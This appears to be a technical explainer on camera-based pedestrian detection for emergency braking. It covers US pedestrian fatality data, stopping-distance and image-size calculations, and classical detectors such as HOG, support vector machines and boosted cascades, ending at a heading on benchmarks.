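# Camera-based pedestrian detection for collision avoidance: how the detectors work and how their safety is measured

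## What pedestrian emergency braking has to do, and how little time it has

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking, or pedestrian AEB, applies a car's brakes when a collision with a person is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Many cars do this with a forward camera and a program, trained on labelled images, that finds people in the picture. The first such programs fed hand-designed image measurements to fairly simple classifiers. Deep neural networks have since replaced them, but the task is the same. At town speeds the system has to decide to brake a little over a second before impact, often for someone who has not yet stepped in front of the car. Most fatal pedestrian collisions happen at night.

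### Pedestrian deaths in the United States

In 2024, traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians and injured an estimated 71,635, according to *Pedestrians* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Of the deaths, 76% happened in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk.

Only projections exist for 2025. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 deaths from state records, 7% below the 7,237 that the states counted for 2024. State counts run about 2% higher than federal ones, partly because some states include crashes on private property such as parking lots, so comparing 6,732 with the federal count of 7,080 would understate the fall. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates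 a drop of about 8%.

The share of pedestrian deaths that occur in the dark varies with the type of road. Jackson and colleagues put it at 82% on principal arterials, the large through roads where 38% of the deaths occur, and 55% on local streets. They also report that 1.1% of pedestrian crashes with a turning vehicle were fatal, compared with 11.9% where the vehicle was not turning. Cars going straight ahead are faster, which probably explains the difference.

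A forward-looking system in a car could prevent only some of these deaths. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule that requires pedestrian AEB on new light vehicles, attributes 65% of pedestrian deaths to a strike by the front of a light vehicle. The rest involve heavy trucks, other vehicle types or another part of the vehicle.

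### From image to brakes

A detector takes each image from the camera and returns boxes around the people it finds, each with a confidence score. The system discards any box that scores below a set value, the confidence threshold. A single box gives a person's position but not their movement, so a tracking stage links boxes from successive images to the same person and estimates where that person is heading. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera methods for protecting people outside cars, calls these stages visual perception and motion modelling. It adds a third, behaviour understanding, which covers attempts to infer whether someone intends to cross.

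The system next estimates whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian will meet. The central quantity is the time to collision, the number of seconds left before impact if both keep their present speed and direction. For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the meeting point, it is *d*/*v*, so a car doing 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) at a distance of 22 m has about two seconds. Production systems refine this estimate. Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* lists changing paths, uncertainty in the sensor readings and the chance that the driver will brake or steer away among the things the software has to allow for.

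As the time to collision shrinks, the car responds in stages. A forward collision warning first alerts the driver with a sound and a light, and sometimes a vibration. The system then brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently. Some cars pre-charge the brakes at the warning stage so that they respond faster.

Some pedestrian braking systems combine a camera with radar, and others use radar alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested eight small SUVs from eight makers, model years 2019 to 2022, on a fully dark track. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, the group included systems with one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, and radar alone. A camera is better at identifying an object, while radar measures its distance and closing speed directly. Some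 of the eight did much better than others in the dark, but no sensor type performed best overall. The test had too few cars of each type to rank the types, but it suggests that adding radar is not enough to solve the problem of darkness.

### Missed pedestrians and false alarms

A pedestrian emergency braking system can fail to brake for a person in danger or brake when nobody is in danger. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, because the detector finds more people but also reports more boxes with no person in them.

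If the system misses a pedestrian, only the driver's braking can reduce the impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 recent US crashes to estimate how the risk of injury and death rises with that speed. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives the main results. At 20 mph (32 km/h) a pedestrian had a 1% risk of death and an 18% risk of serious injury. At 25 mph (40 km/h) the risk of serious injury was 32%. The risk of death was 19% at 35 mph (56 km/h) and over 80% at 50 mph (80 km/h). Between 15 and 35 mph, the risk of serious injury rose from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a pickup of median height. With only 202 crashes, the estimates are less certain at the lowest and highest speeds, but the risk rises so steeply between them that braking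 too late to prevent contact can still save a life.

US regulators have investigated false alarms in emergency braking. In January 2025 NHTSA opened a further stage of an investigation into an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes the fault as sudden deceleration that raises the risk of a collision. Claims Journal (2024) reported that at an earlier stage the agency had 46 complaints, including three reports of crashes or fires and two of injuries. A separate investigation covered nearly 3 million Hondas and had drawn 1,294 complaints by April 2024, according to AP News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024). These cases concern emergency braking in general, not pedestrian detection in particular, and a complaint is not a confirmed fault. But unnecessary braking creates the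 same hazard whatever triggers it, because the driver behind has no reason to expect a stop.

Hitting a person is far worse than braking for nothing, but false alarms are still a serious constraint because cars so seldom need to brake for a pedestrian. Based on the mileage figures in Jackson and colleagues, US traffic covered about 3,290 billion miles in 2024, with roughly one pedestrian killed or injured for every 42 million miles. A camera running at 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If a detector put a false box in only one of every 10,000 images, it would produce about eleven false boxes an hour, so no carmaker could let a single box trigger full braking. The usual remedy is to wait until the detector finds a pedestrian in several images, but the car keeps moving toward the pedestrian during the wait.

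### Stopping distance

How much distance there is to use up follows from school mechanics. Let the car travel at speed *v*. Between the moment when light from the pedestrian reaches the camera and the moment when the brakes take hold there is a delay *t*, the latency of the whole chain, during which the car covers *v* × *t* at full speed. The brakes then slow it at a constant deceleration *a*. It needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, and so covers another *v*²/2*a*. The total is

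stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A delay of 0.4 seconds is reasonable for current cars. Driving Vision News (2026) reports figures from the carmaker Stellantis of 210 to 340 milliseconds for sensing, combining the sensor data and deciding, plus 250 milliseconds for the brakes to reach full force. If the force rises steadily, the build-up has about the same effect as 125 milliseconds of no braking followed by full braking, so the total delay is between 0.33 and 0.47 seconds. A deceleration of 9 m/s², a little under 1 g, represents hard braking on dry asphalt.

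At 40 km/h the car then travels 4.4 m during the delay and 6.9 m under braking, or 11.3 m in total. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) it travels 6.7 m and 15.4 m, or about 22 m. Dividing these distances by the speed shows that the system must act on an image taken at least *t* + *v*/(2*a*) before impact, which is 1.0 second at 40 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 60 km/h. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) reports daylight track tests in which a Honda Accord at 40 km/h began to brake 11.2 to 11.7 m from the dummy. It stopped with more than 2 m to spare because it had finished sensing and deciding before it began to brake.

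A small delay past the deadline greatly increases the speed of impact. Under constant braking, a car still has half its original speed after three-quarters of the braking distance, so most of the slowing happens in the last few metres, which a late start removes. If a car at 40 km/h starts the process 0.2 seconds too late, or six images at 30 a second, it hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h, close to the 15 mph (24 km/h) at which IIHS puts the risk of serious injury at 10%.

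Road grip limits the deceleration *a*. On a surface that allows only half the deceleration of a dry road, a car at 40 km/h needs 1.6 seconds of warning, as much as a car at 80 km/h needs in the dry.

### Where the pedestrian is at the last useful moment

In AAA's tests, a person walks across the road at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), timed so that the middle of the bumper would hit them. At the last useful moment at 40 km/h, the person has 1.0 second left to walk, so they are about 1.4 m from the point of impact. A car 1.8 m wide reaches 0.9 m to either side of its centre line, so the pedestrian is still half a metre outside its path when the system has to commit to full braking. At 60 km/h, they are 1.8 m from the point of impact, almost a metre outside the car's path.

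If the system waits until the person is actually in front of the car, the car cannot stop in time. The person gets there 0.65 seconds before impact, when a car at 40 km/h is 7.2 m away. The car travels 4.4 m of this during the delay, and braking over the remaining 2.8 m slows it only to about 31 km/h. To avoid contact, the system has to brake on a prediction that the person will walk into the car's path, but the person may stop at the kerb. In the images available at that moment, a pedestrian about to stop and one about to walk on may look alike. Some false alarms therefore happen even though the detector has correctly located a real pedestrian.

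This problem is harder for warnings, which must leave the driver time to react. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a useful warning at 40 km/h must come 2.1 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is still nearly 3 m from the impact point and 2 m outside the car's path. Many people that close to a road never step into it. Because an unnecessary beep does much less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop, it makes sense to warn early and brake late.

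Someone who steps out from behind a parked car may not give the system that much warning. Stellantis analysed a 50 km/h test with a hidden pedestrian and found, according to Driving Vision News, that the car has to brake immediately at 1 g. The system therefore has little time in that test to wait for more images.

### How large a pedestrian appears

The deadline also fixes how small a person the detector must be able to find. In a simple pinhole model of a camera, the height of a person in the image is

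pixel height ≈ focal length × real height / distance

with the focal length in pixels. In 2012 Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, applied this to a camera that they had chosen to resemble automotive ones, with images of 640 by 480 pixels and a focal length of about 1,000 pixels. A person 1.8 m tall is then roughly 1,800/*d* pixels high at a distance of *d* metres. At 55 km/h an 80-pixel person is 22.5 m and about 1.5 seconds away, while a 30-pixel person is 60 m and about 4 seconds away.

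Dollár and colleagues concluded that detection matters most for pedestrians between 30 and 80 pixels tall in the image. Above 80 pixels, there may be too little time left to alert the driver. Below 30 pixels, their human annotators had trouble recognising pedestrians reliably, and people that far away are less relevant. About 69% of the pedestrians in their Los Angeles footage were between these limits, where most detectors of the time did poorly. Pixel heights increase in proportion to the camera's resolution, and a 1.2 m child appears a third shorter than a 1.8 m adult at the same distance.

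The table combines the two formulas to show the situation at the last useful moment for a range of speeds. It uses the same 0.4-second delay, 9 m/s² deceleration, 5 km/h walker and 2012 camera.

| Car speed | Distance to impact | Time to collision | Pedestrian's distance from impact point | Height in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 11.3 m | 1.0 s | 1.4 m | 159 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 16.3 m | 1.2 s | 1.6 m | 111 pixels |
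| 60 km/h | 22.1 m | 1.3 s | 1.8 m | 81 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 36.3 m | 1.6 s | 2.3 m | 50 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 54.0 m | 1.9 s | 2.7 m | 33 pixels |

A pedestrian first detected at a larger size than these is already too close for the system to react in time. The first detection has to come even earlier, when the person is smaller in the image, because tracking needs several images. In town, the person is tall in the image, and the hard part is predicting what they will do. At 100 km/h, the person is barely above the size at which the annotators struggled. According to Jackson and colleagues, about a sixth of US pedestrian deaths happen on interstates and freeways, and more than 80% of the deaths on those roads happen in the dark.

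The pixel heights in the table also assume that the camera can see the whole body. In some tests on low beam with no street lighting, the camera sees only the pedestrian's legs, according to Driving Vision News, so the visible part of the person is much smaller than those heights.

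## Support vector machines and boosted cascades

Until the mid-2010s, most pedestrian detectors cut a small rectangle out of the camera image, converted its pixels into a list of measurements by a fixed procedure, and passed the list to a classifier that decided whether the rectangle contained a person. Engineers designed the procedure by hand and trained only the classifier on examples. The two dominant types of classifier were the support vector machine and the boosted cascade. Each decision had to take little computation, because the detector repeated it thousands of times for every image.

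### The sliding window

A classifier of this kind accepts a window of one fixed size, for instance 64 pixels wide and 128 high, with a standing person about 96 pixels tall. The detector moves the window across the image in small steps and classifies every position. To find larger people, it repeatedly shrinks the image by a constant factor and scans again, until the image is smaller than the window. To find smaller people, it has to enlarge the image first.

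The step sizes determine the number of windows. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a 64×128 window that moves 8 pixels at a time has 73 positions across and 45 down, for a total of 3,285 windows. Repeatedly shrinking the image by a factor of 1.2 and rescanning it adds seven scans and brings the total to about 8,000. These scans cover only people at least 96 pixels tall, but for a car at 60 km/h, a pedestrian is just 81 pixels tall at the last moment when detection is useful. Starting with the image enlarged to twice its size lowers the minimum height to 48 pixels and raises the total to about 46,000 windows. At 30 images a second, the classifier must process about 1.4 million windows a second.

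Almost all of these windows contain no pedestrian, so even a very accurate classifier produces many false boxes. One false box in every 10,000 images is still far too many for braking, but it corresponds to only one error in 460 million windows. At useful detection rates, the pedestrian classifiers described below made errors at least a thousand times as often. Systems in vehicles therefore also had to limit where they searched and compare results over several images.

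The detector usually finds a single person in several windows at neighbouring positions and scales. Non-maximum suppression reduces these detections to one box. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A typical limit on overlap is 0.5.

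This step can discard a correct detection. Suppose two pedestrians walk almost side by side, and their boxes are each 40 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 10 pixels. The intersection over union is 30/50, or 0.6, and the detector reports one person. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used a cruder rule for faces, grouping all boxes that overlapped at all and averaging their corners. That rule suits faces better than pedestrians, because faces in a photograph seldom overlap and pedestrians on a pavement often do.

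### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. If **x** is the list of measurements from a window, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, its score is

*f*(**x**) = **w** · **x** + *b*

A positive score means "person" and a negative one "no person". The score is also the detector's measure of confidence, and engineers can set the threshold above or below zero.

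Geometrically, the points where *f*(**x**) = 0 form a flat boundary between two classes of examples. When the classes do not overlap, many boundaries separate them perfectly. Training selects the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side, because new examples that differ slightly from the training examples are then less likely to fall on the wrong side. If the nearest examples score +1 and −1, the strip is 2/‖**w**‖ wide, so the widest margin comes from the smallest weights. Real images of people and backgrounds do overlap, and training therefore minimises

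½‖**w**‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ f*(**x***ᵢ*))

where *yᵢ* is +1 for a person and −1 for background. The second term charges for every example that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side, and the constant *C* sets how heavily. Examples well outside the margin cost nothing and could be left out without changing the boundary. The remaining ones, the support vectors, give the method its name.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought this classifier to pedestrian detection. *Pedestrian Detection Using Wavelet Templates* (Oren, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 1997) described people by Haar wavelets, which measure the difference in brightness between adjacent rectangles. These wavelets respond to the edge between a body and its background and depend little on the colour of the clothes. Constantine Papageorgiou and Tomaso Poggio later trained a support vector machine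 on a large set of these wavelets at several sizes and orientations.

The main obstacle for this system was its speed. Gavrila and Munder (2007), in *Multi-cue Pedestrian Detection and Tracking from a Moving Vehicle*, read its performance off published graphs. With the full set of colour wavelets, it detected about 70% of pedestrians with 0.15 false positives per image, but took 20 minutes per image on a 200 MHz computer. A version with a reduced set of grey-scale wavelets processed ten images a second and detected the same share, but with about 3 false positives per image. These figures are rough because the test set had only 123 images with pedestrians and 50 without.

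### Histograms of oriented gradients

Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, kept the support vector machine but replaced the wavelets with a descriptor called HOG, which records the direction of the edges in each small part of the window. HOG was the standard pedestrian feature for most of a decade.

The computation starts with the brightness gradient at every pixel. The horizontal gradient *gₓ* is the brightness of the pixel to the right minus that of the pixel to the left, and the vertical gradient *g_y* is the brightness of the pixel below minus that of the pixel above. The strength of the edge is √(*gₓ*² + *g_y*²), and its orientation is the angle whose tangent is *g_y*/*gₓ*. For example, if the pixels to the right and left have brightness 100 and 60, *gₓ* is 40. If those below and above have brightness 80 and 50, *g_y* is 30. The strength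 is then 50 and the angle is about 37°.

The detector next divides the 64×128 window into cells of 8×8 pixels, which gives 8 columns and 16 rows. Each cell has a histogram with nine 20° bins covering 0° to 180°. Opposite directions share a bin because a dark coat against a light wall should look the same as a light coat against a dark wall. Every pixel adds its edge strength to the two nearest bins in proportion to how close they are. The pixel in the example, at 37°, adds about 33 to the bin centred on 30° and 17 to the bin centred on 50°.

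Edge strengths depend on lighting, so the descriptor normalises them locally. It joins each square of 2×2 neighbouring cells into a block of 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, **v**, and divides them by √(‖**v**‖² + *ε*²), where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the contrast in part of the image doubles, the gradients and the divisor both double, so the result hardly changes. A shadow over half of a person therefore has little effect on the numbers. Normalisation helps less at night because it cannot recover edges that the camera did not record or that are weaker than the sensor noise.

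Blocks overlap by one cell, so 7 fit across the window and 15 fit down it. The complete description has

7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers

and the linear support vector machine has 3,780 weights, plus the constant. Most cells belong to four blocks and so appear four times with different normalisation. The repetition looks wasteful, but Dalal and Triggs found that high-quality normalisation in overlapping blocks was important for good results. They also found that fine detail mattered for the gradients and their orientation, while position could be fairly coarse. A leg can therefore move by a few pixels without changing the description much.

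The training procedure mattered too. No training set can hold every kind of image without a pedestrian, and most such images are easy to recognise. After a first round of training, Dalal and Triggs ran the detector on photographs without people, added the windows it mistook for pedestrians to the training set, and trained it again. Nearly all later detectors used some version of this step.

The new features separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on MIT's earlier pedestrian images, so those images could not be used to measure further progress. Dalal and Triggs therefore assembled a harder set, known as INRIA after their institute, with over 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and settings. Their detector missed about 11% of the people in this set at one false positive per 10,000 windows. With the 8,000 windows per image calculated above, that is 0.8 false positives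 per image, which is partly why later benchmarks counted errors per image.

### Part models

A HOG detector has one weight for each edge direction at each position in the window, so it works best for an upright person whose limbs are roughly where they were in the training images. Several groups tried to handle more varied poses by detecting parts of the body separately. An early system by Mohan, Papageorgiou and Poggio, which Gavrila and Munder summarise, had separate classifiers for the head, the legs and each arm. It checked that the parts were in plausible positions, then used another classifier to combine their scores.

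Deformable part models, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and others introduced in 2008, learned the parts without labels for them. A coarse HOG template, the root, covers the whole body, and several finer templates cover parts at twice the resolution. The score of a window is

score = root score + Σ max over positions (part score − deformation cost)

where the deformation cost grows with the distance between a part and its usual place. A raised arm can still contribute if the edge evidence for it outweighs the cost of its displacement. Training alternated between finding the best part positions with the current weights and updating the weights with those positions fixed. The models coped better with varied poses, but they needed a person large enough in the image for the parts to be visible.

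### Boosted cascades

Viola and Jones focused on speed. Their face detector processed 15 images of 384 by 288 pixels a second on a 700 MHz processor. They combined features that were very fast to compute with a method for selecting a few good ones, and the detector stopped processing most image windows almost immediately.

The features are differences between sums of pixels in adjacent rectangles, much like the MIT wavelets. An intermediate table, the integral image, makes them cheap. Its entry at position (*x*, *y*) is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that position, including the pixel itself:

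*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *i*(*x*′, *y*′) for all *x*′ ≤ *x* and *y*′ ≤ *y*

One pass over the image fills the table. To find the sum inside any rectangle, the detector takes the entry at the lower right corner, subtracts the entries at the lower left and upper right, and adds back the entry at the upper left, which has been subtracted twice. This takes four lookups whatever the rectangle's size, so the detector can enlarge its features instead of shrinking the image.

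A 24×24 window allows more than 180,000 such features, too many to compute for every window. Each one becomes a weak classifier by means of a threshold: it accepts windows in which the feature's value is on one side and rejects the rest. Few weak classifiers are much better than guessing. AdaBoost, a training algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, builds a strong classifier out of them in rounds:

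1. Give every training example a weight.
2. Choose the weak classifier with the lowest weighted error *ε*.
3. Multiply the weights of all correctly classified examples by *β* = *ε*/(1 − *ε*), rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.

If the first weak classifier has an error of 20%, *β* is 0.25, and the correctly classified examples keep a quarter of their weight. Their total falls from 0.8 to 0.2, equal to that of the misclassified examples. After every round, the examples that the latest classifier got wrong carry exactly half the total weight. Choosing that classifier again would be no better than chance, so the algorithm has to choose a feature that adds new information.

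The final classifier adds the votes of the chosen features, each weighted by log(1/*β*), and accepts a window if the accepting votes have at least half the total weight. A feature with a 20% error rate counts about seven times as much as one with a 45% error rate. In the face detector, the early features had error rates of 10% to 30%. Later features, chosen after the training examples were reweighted toward hard cases, had error rates of 40% to 50%.

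A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces with one false positive in 14,084 windows, but took 0.7 seconds per image. Viola and Jones instead arranged many classifiers in a cascade. The first stage has very few features and examines every window. Each later stage has more features and examines only the windows that all previous stages have accepted. In one of their experiments, a stage with two features kept all the faces in a validation set and removed 60% of the other windows, using about 60 processor instructions per window.

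The overall rates are products of the rates at each stage. If ten stages each keep 99% of the pedestrians and 30% of the background windows that reach them, the cascade keeps

- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the pedestrians
- 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006% of the background windows

If each of ten stages passes 30% of background windows, a detector that scans 46,000 windows per image produces about one false box in every four images. On average, a background window reaches only 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … ≈ 1.4 stages. Misses accumulate across stages because no later stage can restore a window that an earlier one has rejected. If each stage kept 95% of pedestrians, the full cascade would keep only 60%.

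Standard AdaBoost minimises total error without distinguishing misses from false positives. Viola and Jones corrected for this by lowering each stage's threshold after training until the stage missed almost nothing. Their paper *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* addresses the problem during training, by penalising misses more heavily than false positives.

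The complete face detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but evaluated an average of only about ten features per window. On 130 test photographs with 507 faces, it found 88.4% of the faces and made 31 false detections in 75 million windows.

### Motion and the limits of rectangles

Pedestrians are harder to detect than faces because their clothing and poses vary more. In *Detecting Pedestrians Using Patterns of Motion and Appearance*, Viola, Jones and Snow (2003) added motion to the cascade. They subtracted each video image from the next, first directly and then with the second image shifted one pixel up, down, left and right in turn. The difference almost disappears where the shift matches a person's movement. Rectangle features on these five difference images indicate how much a region moves and in which direction. AdaBoost chose from these and from features on the ordinary image, and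 four of the first five it selected concerned motion.

They tested this detector and one without motion features on two street sequences. On the first, both found about 80% of the pedestrians, with about one false positive per 400,000 windows, or one every two images. On the second, which had trees and grass, the detector with motion features kept this false positive rate, while the other produced one false positive per 15,000 windows. The detector with motion features could find people as small as 20 by 15 pixels and took a quarter of a second per image.

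These results do not carry over directly to a car. The experiments used a stationary surveillance camera, so a moving person contrasted with a motionless background. From a moving car, the whole scene shifts between images, and nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so shifting one image by a pixel cannot cancel the background. Gavrila and Munder also point out that a surveillance camera looking down shows people mostly against uniform grey road, while a camera in a car shows them against other vehicles, buildings and signs.

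In *Monocular Pedestrian Detection* (2009), Enzweiler and Gavrila compared four detectors on images from a moving vehicle: a wavelet cascade, HOG with a linear support vector machine, and two systems of the type used in Gavrila's own research. HOG did clearly better when image resolution was high and computing time was plentiful. The cascade did better at low resolution and near real-time speeds, so a carmaker at the time had to give up some accuracy to get a detector that ran fast enough.

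### Channel features

Later boosted detectors largely removed that choice by giving the cascade better features. Integral channel features, which Piotr Dollár and others published in 2009, are computed from ten images of the same scene, called channels. Three hold colour, one holds the strength of the gradient, and six hold the gradient at different orientations, as in a HOG histogram. The detector computes an integral image for each channel, and AdaBoost selects rectangles from all ten. This lets the classifier use HOG's edge information with a few table lookups.

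Aggregated channel features, from 2014, made the selection simpler. The detector adds up each channel in fixed blocks of 4×4 pixels, so a 64×128 window becomes 16 × 32 × 10 = 5,120 numbers, and each decision in the boosted classifier uses one of them. Dollár and his colleagues also avoided recomputing the channels for every image size. When an image shrinks by a factor *s*, its average gradient is multiplied by roughly a fixed power of *s*. The detector can therefore compute the channels once for each halving of the image size and estimate them for the sizes in between.

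The 2012 comparison by Dollár and colleagues gives speeds for images of 640 by 480 pixels and people at least 100 pixels tall. The original HOG detector processed about 0.25 images a second. Integral channel features ran at 1.2 images a second, and a version that estimated the features at intermediate image sizes ran at 6.5. Aggregated channel features later exceeded 30 images a second on an ordinary computer, and by then speed was no longer the main reason a car might miss a pedestrian.

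### The PROTECTOR system

Developers built pedestrian detection systems for vehicles before detectors were fast enough to scan the whole image. PROTECTOR, a European research project that ran until March 2003, built three vehicles that warned the driver about pedestrians and cyclists but did not brake by themselves. *PROTECTOR Final Report* (Cicilloni, 2003) describes a truck with short-range radar, an Alfa Romeo with a laser scanner and a Mercedes-Benz estate car with two cameras 25 cm apart. DaimlerChrysler equipped the Mercedes, and Dariu Gavrila's group there developed the vision system.

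Gavrila and Munder described a later version of the camera system. It ran five modules in sequence, each discarding some candidates before passing the rest to the next module, which needed more computation.

The first used the two cameras to measure distance. A point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and

distance = focal length × camera spacing / difference in position

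With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the cameras 25 cm apart, a point 10 m away shifts by 25 pixels between the two images, and a point 25 m away shifts by 10 pixels. The module kept only regions where enough points lay at a common distance and where a person standing on the ground at that distance would have a plausible size. This step eliminated most of the image.

The second module compared the edges in each remaining place with outlines from a set of several thousand pedestrian shapes. For each outline it tried, it calculated the chamfer distance, which is the average distance from the outline's points to their nearest edges in the image. A small gap in the edges changes this average only slightly. To avoid trying every outline, the group arranged them in a three-level tree, where one typical outline stood for a cluster of similar ones. If the typical outline fitted badly, the search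 skipped the whole cluster.

An outline is not enough to identify a person, since posts and tree trunks have similar edges. The third module therefore classified the brightness pattern inside the candidate. It contained several small neural networks, each specialised in one cluster of body poses, and combined them by

*F*(**x**) = Σ *wᵢ*(**x**) *fᵢ*(**x**)

where *fᵢ* is the output of network *i*, and *wᵢ* is the probability, derived from the outline match, that the person has pose *i*. Gavrila and Munder had also tried a support vector machine. It was about as accurate, but took roughly three times as much computing.

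The fourth module laid the matching outline over one camera image as a mask and checked whether the pixels inside it matched the other image at the estimated distance. Candidates that consisted partly of distant background failed this check. Finally, a tracker linked detections over time. It started a new track only after several detections in a row and ended a track after several misses.

#### Field tests in Aachen

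The project team drove the cars through Aachen, Germany, at about 30 km/h in dry weather. Ten members of the test team stood beside the road or crossed it among the ordinary pedestrians. The Mercedes made one drive with settings chosen to limit false detections and another with settings chosen to find more people. According to Cicilloni, it found 45% of the pedestrians on the first drive and 69% on the second. The report's counts work out at about 4 false tracks a minute on the first drive and 12 on the second. The laser scanner in the Alfa Romeo detected more people in each scan but produced about 18 false detections a second on the first drive.

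Volunteers then drove the vehicles. One said of the laser car, "it warns always and for everything. The warnings are worthless". Drivers liked the Mercedes better but also found its false alarms unacceptable. On a test track, where a dummy suddenly appeared from behind a parked vehicle, 74% of the Mercedes drivers judged the warning too late. False alarms and late warnings were already the two main complaints in 2003.

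In 2007, Gavrila and Munder published improved results for two drives, which were probably the same recordings as in the project's report because the route and length match. They used the first drive to set 13 thresholds in the system and tested it on the second, which lasted 24 minutes and had 50 pedestrians in range. The table gives the results for three versions of the system. A pedestrian counts as found if the system matched them in at least one image. "In front" means no more than 1.5 m to either side of the car's centre line.

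| Version | Pedestrians found | False tracks per minute | In front: found | In front: false tracks per minute | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, no time limit | 39 of 50 | 3.5 | 10 of 10 | 0.33 | 162 ms |
| Two cameras, 100 ms limit | 39 of 50 | 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 0.38 | 101 ms |
| One camera, no time limit | 41 of 50 | 15.1 | 9 of 10 | 2.0 | 638 ms |

The second camera reduced false tracks to a quarter and saved time, because the later modules had far fewer places to examine. The perfect score for people in front of the car is based on only ten people. If the system had to match a person in at least half of the images, the version with the time limit found eight of the ten.

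The rules for a match were also generous, partly because the true positions were uncertain. At a distance of 20 m, a detection counted as correct if it was within 2 m sideways and 6 m forward or back of the true position. Two metres is more than the width of a car, so a detector could place a person on the pavement in the road and still be marked correct.

Even in the area directly ahead, the system produced 0.33 false tracks a minute, or about 20 an hour. It also covered only distances between 10 and 25 m. A car at 50 km/h has to act when the pedestrian is 16 m away, which left the system about 0.6 seconds, or six images, to detect and track someone who had just come into range. At 60 km/h it would have had time for one or two images. Gavrila and Munder concluded that such systems needed much more research before they were good enough for real use.

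### The first production systems

Carmakers published little about the classifiers in the cars they sold. Viola and colleagues mentioned in 2003 that an earlier version of Gavrila's shape matching appeared to be a candidate for Mercedes cars. The best technical account of work close to production is a 2004 paper by Amnon Shashua, a founder of the Israeli supplier Mobileye, and two co-authors. Their system used one camera and processed ten images a second. It divided each candidate window into nine fixed regions, described each region separately and grouped the training examples by the direction the person was heading.

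The results Gavrila and Munder list for this system are much better than PROTECTOR's. The system detected 96% of pedestrians moving toward the car's path, with 5.6 false positives per million images, and 93% of those standing in the path, with 83 per million. At ten images a second, these rates equal one false alarm in five hours of driving and three an hour, respectively. The tests covered between one and five hours, so the first rate may come from a single false alarm. Gavrila and Munder warn against close comparisons because researchers defined the detection area and a correct match differently or not at all, and because an easier set of images can change the number of false positives by orders of magnitude.

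Volvo began selling automatic braking for pedestrians in the S60 in 2010, using a camera to recognise people and a radar to measure distance. Its owner's manuals from that period listed conditions consistent with the detectors of the time. The pedestrian had to be at least 80 cm tall and visible as a full figure, with recognisable head, shoulders, arms and legs. The camera's pedestrian detection switched off in darkness and in tunnels, even under street lighting.

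### Why these detectors stopped improving

In *Part-Based Pedestrian Detection and Feature-Based Tracking for Driver Assistance*, Prioletti, Møgelmose and colleagues still described the task as challenging after some ten years of intense research, because of vehicle speed, occlusion, changes in lighting and the extreme variability of people. Faster computers and larger training sets helped less than one might expect, mostly because the features were fixed.

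A linear classifier on HOG has 3,781 adjustable numbers. More training images can improve these numbers but cannot recover what HOG discards, including most colour information and the exact position of edges within a cell. If a lamp post with a sign and a thin person produce nearly the same histograms, no choice of weights will separate them. Boosted channel features let training select from more measurements, but people still decided what the channels contained.

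This problem was worst for small pedestrians. In the camera used by Dollár and colleagues in 2012, a person is 50 pixels tall at the last moment when detection is still useful to a car travelling at 80 km/h. A HOG detector has to enlarge that person to about twice the size to fill its window. Each 8×8 cell then contains information from only about 4×4 real pixels, and an arm may be two or three real pixels wide. Part models look for detail at a still finer resolution, so they had even less information to use.

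Partly hidden people were also hard to detect. A linear classifier sums its score over the whole body, so when a parked car covers the legs, their positive contributions disappear and the car's edges may add negative ones. A cascade can reject such a person at an early stage because of a few features that fall on the hidden part. Viola and colleagues reported that their detector, trained on full figures, did not find partial ones. Separate classifiers for the upper body or for visible parts helped, but each needed its own scan and produced its own false alarms.

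A single template averages over its training examples, which were mostly upright walkers, so it poorly represents someone bending down, sitting in a wheelchair or falling. PROTECTOR's clusters of outlines and the movable parts of deformable models covered more poses, but only those that their designers had allowed for or that occurred often enough in training. Deep networks removed the dependence on fixed measurements by learning them from the images together with the classifier, but small, hidden and unusually posed people remained the hardest to find.

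## How benchmarks count missed pedestrians

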